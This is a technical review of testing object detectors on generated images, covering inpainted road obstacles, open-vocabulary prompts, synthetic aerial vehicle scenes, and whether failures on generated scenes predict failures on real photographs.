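The diffusion model helped, but the detectors still reached only 59% to 69% of their scores on the real frames. Some of the loss comes from small errors in the positions and shapes of the rebuilt cars. PETR scored seven points higher than DETR3D on real frames but 1.5 points lower on the generated ones. A developer who compares detectors on generated images can therefore misjudge which is better, even when the images copy real scenes. *V2VCrafter* (2026), which generates street views from several vehicles at once, runs a similar check by replacing real validation images with generated ones that follow the same annotations.

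Testers can also rebuild generated scenes in the real world. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 rendered scenes, chosen at random from both passed and failed tests, inside a real vehicle with objects such as a phone, a drinks can and a baby seat. For 89% of the features compared, the system was either right in both versions or wrong in both. That figure needs a baseline, because a system that was right 90% of the time in each version would have matching results 82% of the time even if its errors were unrelated. The same approach could work for BEV2EGO's occlusion failures, since two cars on a quiet road would be enough to recreate many of the layouts.

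## Unusual objects painted into real street photographs

SCROD and BEV2EGO generate a whole street scene around a few ordinary cars. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2026; first posted June 2025) instead uses Stable Diffusion to paint unusual objects into real street photographs. The study mainly tested open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt describes.

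### Detectors that take a text prompt

A conventional detector such as Faster R-CNN has a fixed list of classes. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) points out that objects outside the list count as background during training, so the detector learns to ignore them. This is dangerous on a road, where an obstacle may be a sofa or a sheep.

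An open-vocabulary detector takes a text prompt and an image. YOLO-World extracts image features with a YOLOv8 backbone, turns the prompt into a list of numbers with CLIP's text encoder, and scores each box by how well its image features match those numbers. Grounding DINO combines text and image earlier, using the prompt to select which image features to process. In both, rewording the prompt can change every box's confidence score.

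Mütze and colleagues tested these two detectors and two others, MDETR and OmDet-Turbo, and compared them with Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector. They tried five prompts, including "object", "object on the street" and "object . animal . person".

### Two ways to choose an object

The first procedure combines random nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, into a hybrid object that has no name. The photographs came from LostAndFound, a collection of road scenes with small obstacles such as toys. The researchers kept the 179 test images that had exactly one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels, about the area of a 55 × 55 square. They made 20 versions of each photograph by painting a hybrid object over the labelled one, for a total of 3,580 pictures, and compared 3,539 of them with the real objects.

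The second procedure used a list of about 80 words that ChatGPT supplied, mostly animals and household goods. Each painting prompt was one of these words followed by "high resolution, standing on the road". The group applied it to LostAndFound and to front-camera photographs from NuImages, a driving dataset. They then removed the failed NuImages pictures by hand, which left 4,102.

Such failures are common. When Ilyas and colleagues later painted over 9,952 cars in NuImages, the generative model replaced 1,307 of them (13%) with another car. In other cases it painted only background. If a test included those empty images, it would record the detector as missing an object that wasn't there.

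Ilyas and colleagues automated the check by using Grounding DINO to detect whether the intended object was there. This is reasonable for making training data, but it would be circular in a test of Grounding DINO, because the check would discard the objects the detector missed. Manual removal is slower but avoids this problem.

### Miss rates on real and generated objects

The table gives miss rates, calculated from the published counts, for the real LostAndFound objects and the hybrid ones. A detector counts as finding an object if it drew a box with a confidence of at least 0.1 and an IoU above 0.5. The last two columns give the average number of false boxes per picture.

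| Detector and prompt | Missed, real | Missed, generated | False boxes, real | False boxes, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 14.0% | 16.4% | 10.5 | 9.7 |
| Grounding DINO, "object on the street" | 9.5% | 26.4% | 11.4 | 9.5 |
| MDETR, "object on the street" | 10.1% | 30.6% | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| OmDet-Turbo, "object on the street" | 29.6% | 26.3% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| YOLO-World, "object" | 87.7% | 89.2% | 0 | 0.01 |
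| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 25.7% | 49.4% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, no prompt | 79.3% | 38.3% | 3.8 | 11.4 |

Grounding DINO did about equally well on both sets with the prompt "object". The 2.4-point difference is within the sampling error for 179 photographs. Adding "on the street" to the prompt lowered its miss rate on real objects but raised it on generated ones. So whether the generated objects are harder to detect than real ones depends on the prompt, even for a single detector.

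The generated objects also changed the ranking of the detectors. YOLO-World prompted with "object on the street" missed about a third as many real objects as Faster R-CNN, but more of the generated ones. At this cut-off, a developer who tested only on the generated pictures would have picked the wrong detector for real obstacles.

Faster R-CNN's improvement calls for caution because its false boxes tripled, even though most of each photograph had not changed. One likely reason is that a hybrid object resembles several of the detector's classes, so the detector draws a low-confidence box for each. The extra boxes would also make it more likely that one overlaps the true box enough to count as a match.

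The area under the precision–recall curve accounts for false boxes and shows a smaller change in ranking. With the best prompt for each detector, YOLO-World fell from 58.7 points on real objects to 28.5 on generated ones, and from second place to third. Faster R-CNN stayed last, with 2.4 points on real objects and 4.0 on generated ones. However, some sensible answers still count as errors. For example, a box around a parked car counts as false because only the obstacle is labeled, even though the car is also an object on the street.

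In other circumstances, painted objects can preserve the ranking that models get on real ones. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested 40 segmentation networks, which label every pixel, on street photographs with unknown objects painted in. The networks' scores on these images correlated strongly with their scores on real unusual objects. All 40 had learned from the same street dataset, whereas the five detectors differ in their training data and in whether they take a prompt. The two results are also compatible because a few of the 40 networks could change rank without weakening the correlation much.

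### Why AP fell

Grounding DINO's AP with the prompt "object" fell from 54.9 on real objects to 19.8 on generated ones. This surprised Mütze and colleagues because the painted objects are clearly visible. They suggested that a lack of photorealism might be responsible.

That explanation doesn't fit the other scores well. At an IoU of 0.5, the area under Grounding DINO's precision–recall curve was 65.2 for real objects and 65.9 for generated ones. If unrealistic painting made the objects hard to recognise, this score should have fallen too. AP also averages over stricter IoU thresholds, so its drop seems to come from boxes that fit the generated objects less well.

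The true box is a more likely cause of the fall in AP than the detector. The label still marks the original object's area, which the painted object may not fill. Suppose the label is 100 × 130 pixels and the new object covers 80 × 100 of them. A perfect box around the new object has an IoU of 8,000/13,000 = 0.62, which passes only three of the ten thresholds. If every detection were like this, AP would be three tenths of 65.9, or 19.8, the same as the reported value. The exact match is a coincidence of the chosen sizes, but the example shows that a modest difference between the label and the new object is enough to explain the whole fall.

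Results at a looser threshold support this reading. The group lowered the required IoU to 0.1 because objects from the ChatGPT list were often much smaller than their labelled boxes. Grounding DINO's score then rose by 14.7 points on generated objects but only 2.7 on real ones. YOLO-World gained about nine points on both sets, so poorly fitting boxes don't explain why it did worse on generated objects.

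Ilyas and colleagues also found that correcting the boxes around painted objects made them much more useful for training. A detector trained with the original boxes had an AP of 1.3 on a set of real road obstacles, compared with 46.9 with corrected boxes. In another comparison, adding painted objects to the training data raised the share of real LostAndFound objects found from 28.7% to 64.6% and reduced the number of false boxes. The painted objects must therefore have a lot in common with real ones, at least for the detector.

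### Scenes that are hard whatever the object

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* mainly concludes that open-vocabulary detectors depend strongly on where an object is, rather than on what it is. The researchers made four sets of images by painting objects into the 179 LostAndFound scenes, using slightly different settings for each set and 20 images per scene, and counted the misses in each scene. The rank correlation of these counts between any two sets was between 0.90 and 0.96. Some scenes nearly always caused misses, and most caused none.

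These correlations are so high partly because each count combines 20 pictures, which averages out the differences between objects. If R is the correlation between two sets of 20 and each picture contributes one hit or miss, the correlation r between single pictures of the same scene is roughly

r = R / (20 − 19R)

For R = 0.94, this gives r = 0.44. The scene would then account for a little under half of the variation in whether a detector misses a given object, and the rest would come from the object and how the model painted it. The scene matters a great deal, but the correlations don't show that the object matters little.

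The correlation between the real set and the generated ones was only 0.44 to 0.61, but the real set has one picture per scene. By the same calculation, we'd expect a correlation of about √(0.44 × 0.94) = 0.64 even if real objects behaved exactly like painted ones. The generated pictures therefore predicted which real scenes were difficult almost as well as they could have.

In these four sets, each new object took the place of the old one, so its distance from the camera, the size of its box, the lighting and the road surface were the same in all 20 pictures. Any of these could make a scene hard for the detector.

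### Moving objects around the road

Mütze and colleagues selected several photographs, made 2,000 copies of each, and painted an object at a random place on the road in each copy to isolate the effect of location from the rest of the scene. Every object had a box of 100 × 130 pixels. They then mapped how often the detector found the objects that covered each pixel.

Grounding DINO's misses formed clusters, even within one photograph: it nearly always missed objects in some areas and never missed them in others. Chance is a poor explanation where the samples are dense. If the road covers 500,000 pixels, each pixel lies in about 52 of the boxes, and a detector that missed 20% of objects at random would typically find between 69% and 91% of the objects in those boxes. The clusters remained when the group painted only robots into a NuImages photograph, so differences between kinds of object did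 not cause them.

The detectors' weak areas differed between photographs, prompts and detectors. A scene with many misses at the object's original position also had areas where the detector did well. YOLO-World performed poorly over most of the road, while Grounding DINO's misses clustered in distinct areas.

The robot test shows that location matters when the kind of object is fixed, but not that location matters more than meaning. That would also require testing many kinds of object in one spot and comparing the two effects. General prompts such as "object" also direct the detector to find objects of any kind, so a small effect of meaning would be unsurprising. A prompt that named the painted object might give a different result.

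Some separate evidence suggests that the exact kind of object has a limited effect, although it concerns training. Ilyas and colleagues removed from the training data 20 kinds of painted object that also appeared in their real test sets. For one conventional detector, AP fell by at most 1.5 points. For Grounding DINO, AP on LostAndFound fell by 3.6 points, but removing 20 kinds that did not appear in the tests lowered it by 4.1. Grounding DINO seems to have benefited more from variety than from training on the kinds of object in the tests.

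The effect of the prompt is easier to establish, because the pictures stay the same. YOLO-World missed 87.7% of real objects with the prompt "object" and 25.7% with "object on the street". It also produced no false boxes with the shorter prompt, which suggests that the wording lowered all its scores and that a lower cut-off might have recovered many of the objects. *Exploring Open-Vocabulary Models for Category-Free Detection* (Garcia-Fernandez, Cores and Mucientes, 2025) avoids a fixed prompt by taking the words from an automatic caption of each image. This works for a road obstacle only if the caption mentions it.

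### Other explanations for the location effect

The fixed box controls an object's size in the picture but not its apparent size in the world. An object that fills the box at 30 metres is three times as tall as one that fills it at 10 metres. A robot that looks normal near the camera may look far too large further up the road, and the detector could be reacting to the odd scale.

Painting quality may also vary with location, because the model paints each object to fit its surroundings. In a patch of shadow, it might paint a dark, blurred object or none at all. Such failures could explain some of the clusters, but probably not all, because they should make every detector miss objects in the same places, and Grounding DINO and YOLO-World have different blind spots.

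Contrast with the road is harder to rule out as an explanation. In a small control experiment, Mütze and colleagues replaced the LostAndFound objects with plain ovals and ran Grounding DINO with the prompt "object on the street". It found 175 of 179 white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones, and it had found the same number of the real objects as of the grey ovals. It found only one of 16 patches copied from elsewhere on the road, and none of 21 areas where the painting had left no object. The group concludes that the detector responds to the painted content and not just to traces of editing. But the ovals have no content beyond a shape and a shade, so contrast with the road may be enough for detection. If so, the same painted object could be easy to find on dark asphalt and hard to find on a sunlit patch.

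Detectors also do worse in some parts of the image for reasons unrelated to painting. In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a gap of 15.4 AP points between the centre and the edge of ordinary photographs for one detector. Neither object size nor absolute position explained the gap, which they attribute to subtle differences in how objects look in each zone. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023) reports that more training examples in the weaker zone narrow such a gap. But a fixed weakness can't explain blind spots that move from one photograph to the next, so the immediate surroundings are a better candidate.

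An older experiment, which used no generator, shows that surroundings can have this effect. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and moved it around a picture of a living room. Faster R-CNN missed it in several places and called it a chair in another. They suggest that background features leak into the detector's description of the object. In one example, YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra until they blacked out the other pixels. But the sharp edges of their cut-outs may also cause errors.

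A tester could separate these explanations by moving one grey oval and one cut-out photograph of a real obstacle over the same road, scaling each correctly for distance. If the blind spots stayed in place, painting quality could not be the cause. If they disappeared when the tester adjusted the oval's brightness to keep its contrast constant, contrast would be the cause. Mütze and colleagues propose checking more directly in future work by placing real objects on real roads in the areas where the detectors failed.

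## Generated aerial images tested against real aerial data

Mütze and colleagues left testing on real roads for later work. Panev and colleagues included real data in their July 2026 study. They tested vehicle detectors on generated aerial images, collected real photographs of the scene types where the detectors did worst, and retrained the detectors with those photographs. They report gains of up to 13% in AP50, but they measured these gains on the generated images, so the study provides less evidence about real aerial photographs than its abstract suggests.

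### From a list of attributes to a test set

The group started with a taxonomy, a list of attributes and their possible values. It has nine scene types (dense, desert, forest, industrial, plain, residential, rural, scrubland and urban), four seasons, four kinds of weather, and the number, type and colour of the vehicles. The group made the images in five steps.

1. A program picks a random value for each attribute, and the language model GPT-5 turns the values into a prompt. One prompt describes a rural homestead in winter, seen from straight above, with a red and a white vehicle on the gravel drive.
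2. Imagen 3, an image generator from Google, draws the picture. The group preferred it to open models such as Stable Diffusion, which often got the perspective or the scale wrong.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that takes both images and text, names the scene, season and weather in the picture. A text-matching model replaces each name with the closest value in the taxonomy, or adds the name as a new value if none is close enough.
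4. Imagen 3 edits some pictures to produce more examples of rare values, for instance by changing the season, and Gemini checks the results.
5. Two vision-language models, Moondream 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, propose boxes around the vehicles, and a person accepts or rejects each box.

This produced 5,453 images with 304 combinations of scene, season and weather. The published lists allow only 9 × 4 × 4 = 144 combinations, so the others probably include values added in the third step.

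Because of that step, each image's label is based on Gemini's analysis of the image, not on the prompt. If the prompt specified snow but Imagen generated a sunny scene, the image counts as sunny. This rule is sensible, but the paper reports human checks only for the boxes, not these labels.

Editing evened out the number of images per scene type and season, but it made the weather less balanced. The group suspects that Imagen cannot draw some combinations. Some edits also changed too much, such as one that moved and recoloured the cars when the prompt asked only for different weather. Panev and colleagues argue that generation can vary one attribute while holding the others fixed, but their published scores compare groups of different images, not the same scene before and after an edit. Urban and rural images may therefore also differ in shadows, number of cars and much else.

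People accepted 31,519 of the 53,885 proposed boxes, or 58.5%. At the speeds the group cites, one second to check a box and 26 to draw one, this took about 15 hours instead of 228. However, people could reject boxes but not add them. If both models missed a car, it has no label, and a detector that finds it is marked as making a false detection. If a tenth of the vehicles in urban scenes had no label, even a perfect detector would have an AP of about 90 there.

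The group labelled real photographs of central Miami in the same way. The published counts imply that at least 36% of the accepted vehicles in these photographs were proposed by only one of the two models, compared with at least 14% in the generated images. Both models probably missed some vehicles in crowded streets.

Other groups can download the images but may not be able to make more with the same generator. Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists 30 June 2026 as the retirement date for Imagen 3, after which customers lose access.

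### Nine detectors, scored scene by scene

Panev and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and the transformer-based ViTDet on each of three real datasets, producing nine trained detectors. One dataset, DOTAv2, is a large public collection of aerial images. The other two, LINZ from the Selwyn district of New Zealand and UGRC from Utah, come from *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025). The images are tiles of 384 × 384 pixels at 12.5 cm per pixel, so each covers 48 × 48 metres.

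LINZ and UGRC mark only the centre of each vehicle, so the group drew a 42.36-pixel square around every centre, as they did for the other real datasets. Two such squares have an IoU of 0.5 when their centres are 11 to 14 pixels apart (1.4 to 1.8 metres on the ground), depending on the direction of the offset. AP50 here therefore measures whether a detector finds a vehicle's approximate position, not how well the box fits.

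To find weaknesses, the group used attribute-conditioned scoring, which splits the test set by the value of one attribute and computes AP for each part. They called a scene type problematic if a detector's AP50 on it was more than one point below its AP50 on the whole generated set. Urban scenes were problematic for all nine detectors, industrial scenes for seven and desert scenes for two. Like Kim and colleagues' rules, these results give a description that a person can act on.

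The result is the same for all nine detectors, which is too consistent to be chance. But they were all tested on the same images, so a flaw in the urban images or their labels would lower every score. The scale could be wrong, for example. The group shrank Imagen's pictures to 384 pixels and treated each as showing 48 metres of ground, which should make a car about 40 pixels long. But nobody knows how much ground a generated picture shows. If a picture covers several city blocks, its cars would be much smaller than those in the training data.

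Panev and colleagues write that the trends by scene type closely match real-world weaknesses, but they report AP by scene type only for generated images. They also give no correlation like the one Boreiko and colleagues calculated for occlusion, so the strength of the agreement is unknown.

The group had almost everything it needed to compare the ranking of scene types from generated images with one from real images. It had already used Gemini to name the scene types in samples from the three real datasets, which together have more than 72,000 labelled test and validation tiles. Running the nine detectors on those tiles and splitting the results by scene type would give the real-image ranking. With only nine scene types, the correlation between the two rankings would have to be high to mean much, because unrelated rankings reach 0.6 about one time in 20. Gannamaneni and colleagues scored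 a Faster R-CNN by attribute on BDD100k, a set of real driving images, without a generator.

### Adding real photographs of the weak scenes

For the intervention, the group collected 2,284 real tiles of central Miami, 2,000 of industrial Los Angeles and 2,000 of desert on the edges of Phoenix. They added the tiles that matched a detector's weak scene types to its original training data and retrained the detector. The table gives AP50 on the generated images.

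| Original training data | Detector | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTAv2 | Faster R-CNN | 93.8 | 94.7 | 0.9 |
| DOTAv2 | YOLOv8 | 87.2 | 92.3 | 5.1 |
| DOTAv2 | ViTDet | 86.3 | 95.9 | 9.6 |
| LINZ | Faster R-CNN | 87.7 | 95.1 | 7.4 |
| LINZ | YOLOv8 | 92.7 | 95.8 | 3.1 |
| LINZ | ViTDet | 91.5 | 96.1 | 4.6 |
| UGRC | Faster R-CNN | 80.9 | 93.5 | 12.6 |
| UGRC | YOLOv8 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 1.7 |
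| UGRC | ViTDet | 81.6 | 95.0 | 13.4 |

The "13%" is in percentage points and refers to ViTDet's rise from 81.6 to 95.0, a relative gain of 16%. The median gain was 5.1 points, and Faster R-CNN trained on DOTAv2 hardly changed. Eight of the nine detectors ended between 93.5 and 96.1, so the size of the gain depended mainly on how low the detector started.

Adding real photographs of American cities and deserts to the training data improved the detectors' scores on Imagen's pictures. If the low scores had come only from oddities that no real photograph contains, this should have made little difference. The pictures must therefore share something with the added photographs that the original training data lacked.

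They don't show that the detectors had been weak on real cities or later improved there. The group could have measured the weakness by running the original detectors on the Miami tiles it already had before training on any of them, and the improvement by holding some tiles back for testing. Instead, it used all 6,284 new tiles for training.

The gains also seem too broad to come only from fixing a few weak scene types. ViTDet trained on UGRC was 18.4 points short of a perfect score before retraining with the new images and 5.0 points short afterward, a 73% reduction. If the new images had helped only with the weak scene types, those few types would have to account for almost three quarters of the original shortfall. Panev and colleagues report that the supplemented scene types usually gained most, but others probably gained too.

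### Did the targeting matter?

A general improvement could have come from the labels. The same two vision-language models proposed the boxes for the new photographs and the generated test set, whereas the original datasets have labels from other sources. Datasets can differ in whether they include boxes for vans or half-hidden cars. Detectors trained on the new photographs may therefore have learned the test set's labelling conventions, which would raise their scores in every kind of scene.

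The group compared targeted and untargeted data for the detectors trained on DOTAv2, replacing the targeted photographs with the same number of images drawn at random from LINZ or COCO. The random images lowered the scores of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 on most scene types, while the targeted ones raised YOLOv8's score on urban scenes by 11.7 points. ViTDet did better with the random images than the other two detectors, but its largest gains also came from the targeted ones.

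This control matches the number of images but probably not the number of vehicles. In Fang and colleagues' version of LINZ, the training set has 29,495 vehicles in 1.45 million tiles, each 14 metres across. At that density, a 48-metre tile contains 0.24 vehicles on average, so 4,284 random tiles would have about 1,000. The same number of tiles from Miami and Los Angeles contained 13,842 vehicles. COCO is also a poor control because its everyday photographs rarely show a car from directly above.

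The comparison used equal numbers of targeted and untargeted images, so it also cannot support the abstract's claim that targeting needs substantially fewer images than untargeted collection. Testing that claim would require adding untargeted images until the scores matched.

A fairer control would use photographs of residential or rural areas, labelled the same way and containing the same number of vehicles. If these raised the urban score as much as the Miami photographs did, the diagnosis would not have contributed to the improvement.

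Studies without a generator give clearer evidence that targeting a model's failures can work. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) examined an image classifier of hair colour that did badly on blond men. Adding photographs of blond men helped more than the matched control of adding the same number of random photographs from the same collection, especially for the group with the lowest accuracy.

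In *VISLIX* (2025), users identified eight groups of images on which an object detector performed poorly. The researchers then trained the detector for one more pass on data that included extra copies of similar training images. Choosing those images by how well they matched a written description of each group worked best, giving the largest gains in precision for five groups and in recall for five. Both studies suggest that targeted data helps once the weakness is known, but neither shows whether Imagen's pictures identify the right weakness.

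### Generated land and real land

Fang and colleagues had trained the same three kinds of detector on LINZ and DOTA and tested them on real photographs of Utah. They used smaller tiles, so the two columns below are not strictly comparable, but the gap between the columns is very large.

| Trained on | Detector | AP50, generated images | AP50, real Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINZ | Faster R-CNN | 87.7 | 53.1 |
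| LINZ | YOLOv8 | 92.7 | 62.9 |
| LINZ | ViTDet | 91.5 | 55.7 |
| DOTA | Faster R-CNN | 93.8 | 52.5 |
| DOTA | YOLOv8 | 87.2 | 71.4 |
| DOTA | ViTDet | 86.3 | 50.4 |

The ranking also changed. Faster R-CNN trained on DOTA came first on the generated images and fifth in Utah, while YOLOv8 trained on DOTA came fifth on the generated images and first in Utah. The other four detectors kept their places, but with only six in total, this swap lowered the rank correlation to 0.09. A developer who used the generated images to choose a detector for Utah would have picked the second worst of the six.

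Part of the gap comes from the real images having far fewer vehicles for their area. If each generated image shows 48 × 48 metres, the generated images have about 2,500 labelled vehicles per square kilometre, while the Utah test images have about 36. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review, lists scene composition as one of the differences between synthetic and real data.

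A detector that found every vehicle but also reported one false vehicle for every 100 of the small Utah tiles would make about 2,700 false detections in Utah. There are only 1,900 real vehicles there, so most of its reports would be wrong. At the same rate per area, it would make about 640 false detections on the generated images, which contain 31,519 vehicles, so only 2% of its reports would be wrong. A test set full of cars therefore hides false detections that would be a problem in surveys of open country. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) also lists sensor characteristics and background complexity, which could account for some of the remaining gap.

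### Cities were already known to be hard

Even without generated images, there was reason to suspect that urban scenes are hard for vehicle detectors. *Vehicle Detection of Multi-source Remote Sensing Data Using Active Fine-tuning Network* (2020) reported its worst results on a dataset of complex urban scenes and attributed them to trees and shadows, which were a particular problem for black cars. *ORSIm Detector* (2019) reported small roofs among the objects wrongly identified as cars. *A Large-Scale Dataset and a New Method for RemoteSensing Traffic Object Segmentation* (2026) describes a new traffic dataset that deliberately includes vehicles in the shadow of buildings, under bridges and trees, and in packed car parks.

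Detector failures in industrial scenes are not very surprising either. The supplement to *Adapting Vehicle Detectors* (Fang et al., 2025) shows open-vocabulary detectors mistaking rectangular tanks and boxes for cars. An engineer who knew this work could have ordered photographs of Miami and industrial Los Angeles without generating any images.

Counting the scene types in the training data would have given part of the same answer. Rural and residential scenes are the two most common types in LINZ and UGRC and make up over 40% of each, so cities are an obvious gap. But urban scenes are one of the two most common types in DOTAv2, and the detectors trained on it were still weak on Imagen's cities. If that weakness is real, a count would have missed it, and a shortage of urban images can't be the only cause.

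A generator is more useful where real images are scarce. *TALISMAN* (2021) gives "motorcycles at night" as an example of a rare combination on which detectors do badly, and the aerial equivalent might be a city under snow. But Panev and colleagues diagnosed the detectors mainly by scene type, and their test set has little data for finer distinctions. Each combination averages about 18 images and around 100 vehicles, and the rare ones have fewer. Even a well-confirmed weakness on urban scenes would not predict how a detector performs on a snowy industrial estate, or on any single photograph.

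The desert result would make a better test of the method than the urban one, because only two of the nine detectors did badly on desert images, and general knowledge about deserts cannot explain why it was those two. If they also did worst on the real Phoenix photographs before retraining, the generated images would have predicted something that an engineer could not easily have guessed.

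## When a generated failure is evidence about the real world

Panev and colleagues found a weakness on generated cities without checking that their detectors had it on real ones. Before concluding from a failure on a generated scene that a detector is weak in use, a developer has to answer several questions:

- Would a person recognise what the image shows?
- Does the label, including the box, fit the image as it turned out?
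- Did the attribute named in the diagnosis cause the failure, or did a flaw in the generated image?
- Does the failure recur with another object, another way of making the image and another version of the detector?
- Does the scene occur in use, and how often?

If a generated image is unrecognisable or its label is wrong, the detector may not have made a mistake. If a flaw in the image caused the failure, the mistake is genuine but provides little evidence about how the detector performs on images from real cameras. A failure that passes every other check may still involve a scene that almost never occurs.

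### Would a person agree with the label?

Most of the evidence on this comes from software-testing research on image classifiers. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still label it as an animal. A valid input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog can look very strange and still be recognisable as a dog.

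A valid image can also have the wrong label. A test generator typically starts from an image with a known label, such as the digit 5, and changes it until the classifier gives a different answer. The changed image keeps the label 5. If it now clearly shows a 6 and the classifier answers 6, the classifier is right and the label is wrong.

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on three tasks and asked 220 crowdworkers, two per image, what the images showed. For photographs of house numbers, excluding images on which the two workers disagreed, between 61% and 96% of each generator's images were valid. On average, only 38% of the valid images still showed the original digit. The generator Sinvad, which changes the latent input of a generative model, produced 100 failures on this task. Both workers accepted 67 of them as house numbers, but only about six still showed the original digit,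 a 5.

On handwritten digits, 99% of the valid images from DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to the pixels, kept their label, compared with 58% of those from Sinvad, which changes the latent input. Changing the latent input gives a tester more variety, but it can also change what the image shows.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared GANs, diffusion models and variational autoencoders (VAEs) under the same search procedure. VAEs compress images into short lists of numbers and learn to rebuild them. Each search started from an image that the classifier got right and changed the latent input until the classifier made a mistake. The researchers then showed each failure to two of 364 human assessors. The table gives the number of failures that the assessors confirmed as valid and correctly labelled, for the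 larger of two initial step sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Human assessors confirmed 634 of 1,819 failures (35%) across both step sizes. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because images on which the assessors disagreed count as unconfirmed.

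A higher failure rate can come with fewer genuine failures. For house numbers, people confirmed 15 of the 66 failures the diffusion model produced with the smaller step, but only 4 of the 95 it produced with the larger step. A tester who looked only at the AFR would have chosen the larger step.

The procedure explains part of this. It stops at the classifier's first mistake, so it tends to end near the border between two classes, where people may also see a different class. Detector tests share this problem to different degrees. BBGAN's trucks are fixed 3D models, so no camera angle can turn one into a bus, but a diffusion model guided by a detector's loss could make that change.

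### Bad labels collect among the failures

Bad labels can make up a larger share of a detector's recorded failures than of the whole dataset. Mütze and colleagues removed 41 of their 3,580 pictures of hybrid objects by hand, or 1.1%, because the painting had failed. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 582 of the remaining objects. If the 41 pictures had stayed in and contained nothing to find, they would have made up about 7% of its recorded misses.

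For a detector that missed 1% of the objects, or about 35, the same 41 pictures would have made up more than half of the apparent failures. As a detector improves, a larger share of its apparent failures comes from the generator. A label check that was good enough for YOLOv3 may therefore be too lax for a newer model.

A tester can correct for this by asking people to check a random sample of the failures. If the AFR is 80% and people confirm 35 of the 100 failures they check, the corrected rate is 28%. The checkers should also see some images that the detector handled correctly, without knowing which are which. Otherwise, they may look for reasons to excuse or blame the detector.

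Software can do some of the work, but it can reject unusual images that people can read and accept meaningless ones. Riccio and Tonella tested two automated validators, which learn to reconstruct the classifier's training images and reject any new image they reconstruct badly. The validators' verdicts matched people's 78% of the time. People accepted 61% of the black-and-white house numbers that one test generator produced, while the validators accepted at most 1%. The validators accepted all of Sinvad's pizza images, but of the images people agreed on among themselves, they accepted only 60% and saw no real object in the rest. The validators also don't check whether an image still fits its label.

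Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, combine several measures of image similarity with active learning, in which the software chooses images for a person to label next. They report average accuracy at least 12.9% better than their baselines, with active learning contributing 7.5%. People still have to label some of the images, and for a detector they would have to check the box as well as the class.

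### Attribute or artefact?

Suppose a detector misses 5% of cars in real photographs taken in clear weather and 40% in generated pictures of snow. To tell how much of the increase is due to snow, the tester also needs generated pictures of clear weather. If the detector misses 35% of the cars in those, the generator accounts for 30 points of the increase and snow for only five. This comparison is imperfect, because a model that generates clear streets well may generate snow badly.

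Redrawing real scenes measures the generator's effect more directly. In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) used 500 real street photographs in which people had outlined every car, pedestrian and other object. A GAN drew a new picture from each set of outlines, and the same segmentation network processed both versions. Both versions have the same layout, so any difference in the network's score comes from how the GAN drew the scene.

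The network's scores on the real and generated versions correlated at 0.7 for both cars and pedestrians. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, 47% of the worst-scoring tenth of generated pictures would have real counterparts that also scored in the worst tenth, compared with 10% by chance. A low score on a generated picture would then be a useful warning about the real scene, but slightly more than half of these warnings would be false alarms. Some of the correlation may come from object size, because a tiny pedestrian is hard to outline in either version.

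Rosenzweig and colleagues also trained a program to tell the network's results on real pictures from its results on generated ones. The program succeeded, so the network behaved differently on the two sets even though its scores on them were related.

Another check is to make the same scene with a different kind of generator, since a rendering program and a diffusion model are unlikely to introduce the same flaws. This only works if the second generator keeps the scene the same. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* tried using image generators, including GPT-Image-1, to make rendered car cabins look more like photographs, but in some pictures the driver's arms moved or the camera shifted from the front to the side. Style transfer, an older method that copies colours and textures from a reference picture, worked better. It raised agreement with the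 recreated real scenes by 2.6%, although the pictures remained far from real ones on standard measures of similarity.

### Does the failure recur?

A failure in a generated scene may not recur in a more realistic version, so it needs to be tested there. In BBGAN's experiments, views learned on a simple car did not fool YOLOv3 on a detailed one, and most photographs of a toy motorbike taken from BBGAN's views did not fool it either. The test measures the share of generated failures that also fail in the new version. To interpret that share, the tester also needs to know how often scenes that passed in the generated version fail in the new one. If 30% of generated failures also fail on real images, but so do 30% of generated passes, the generated test has no predictive value.

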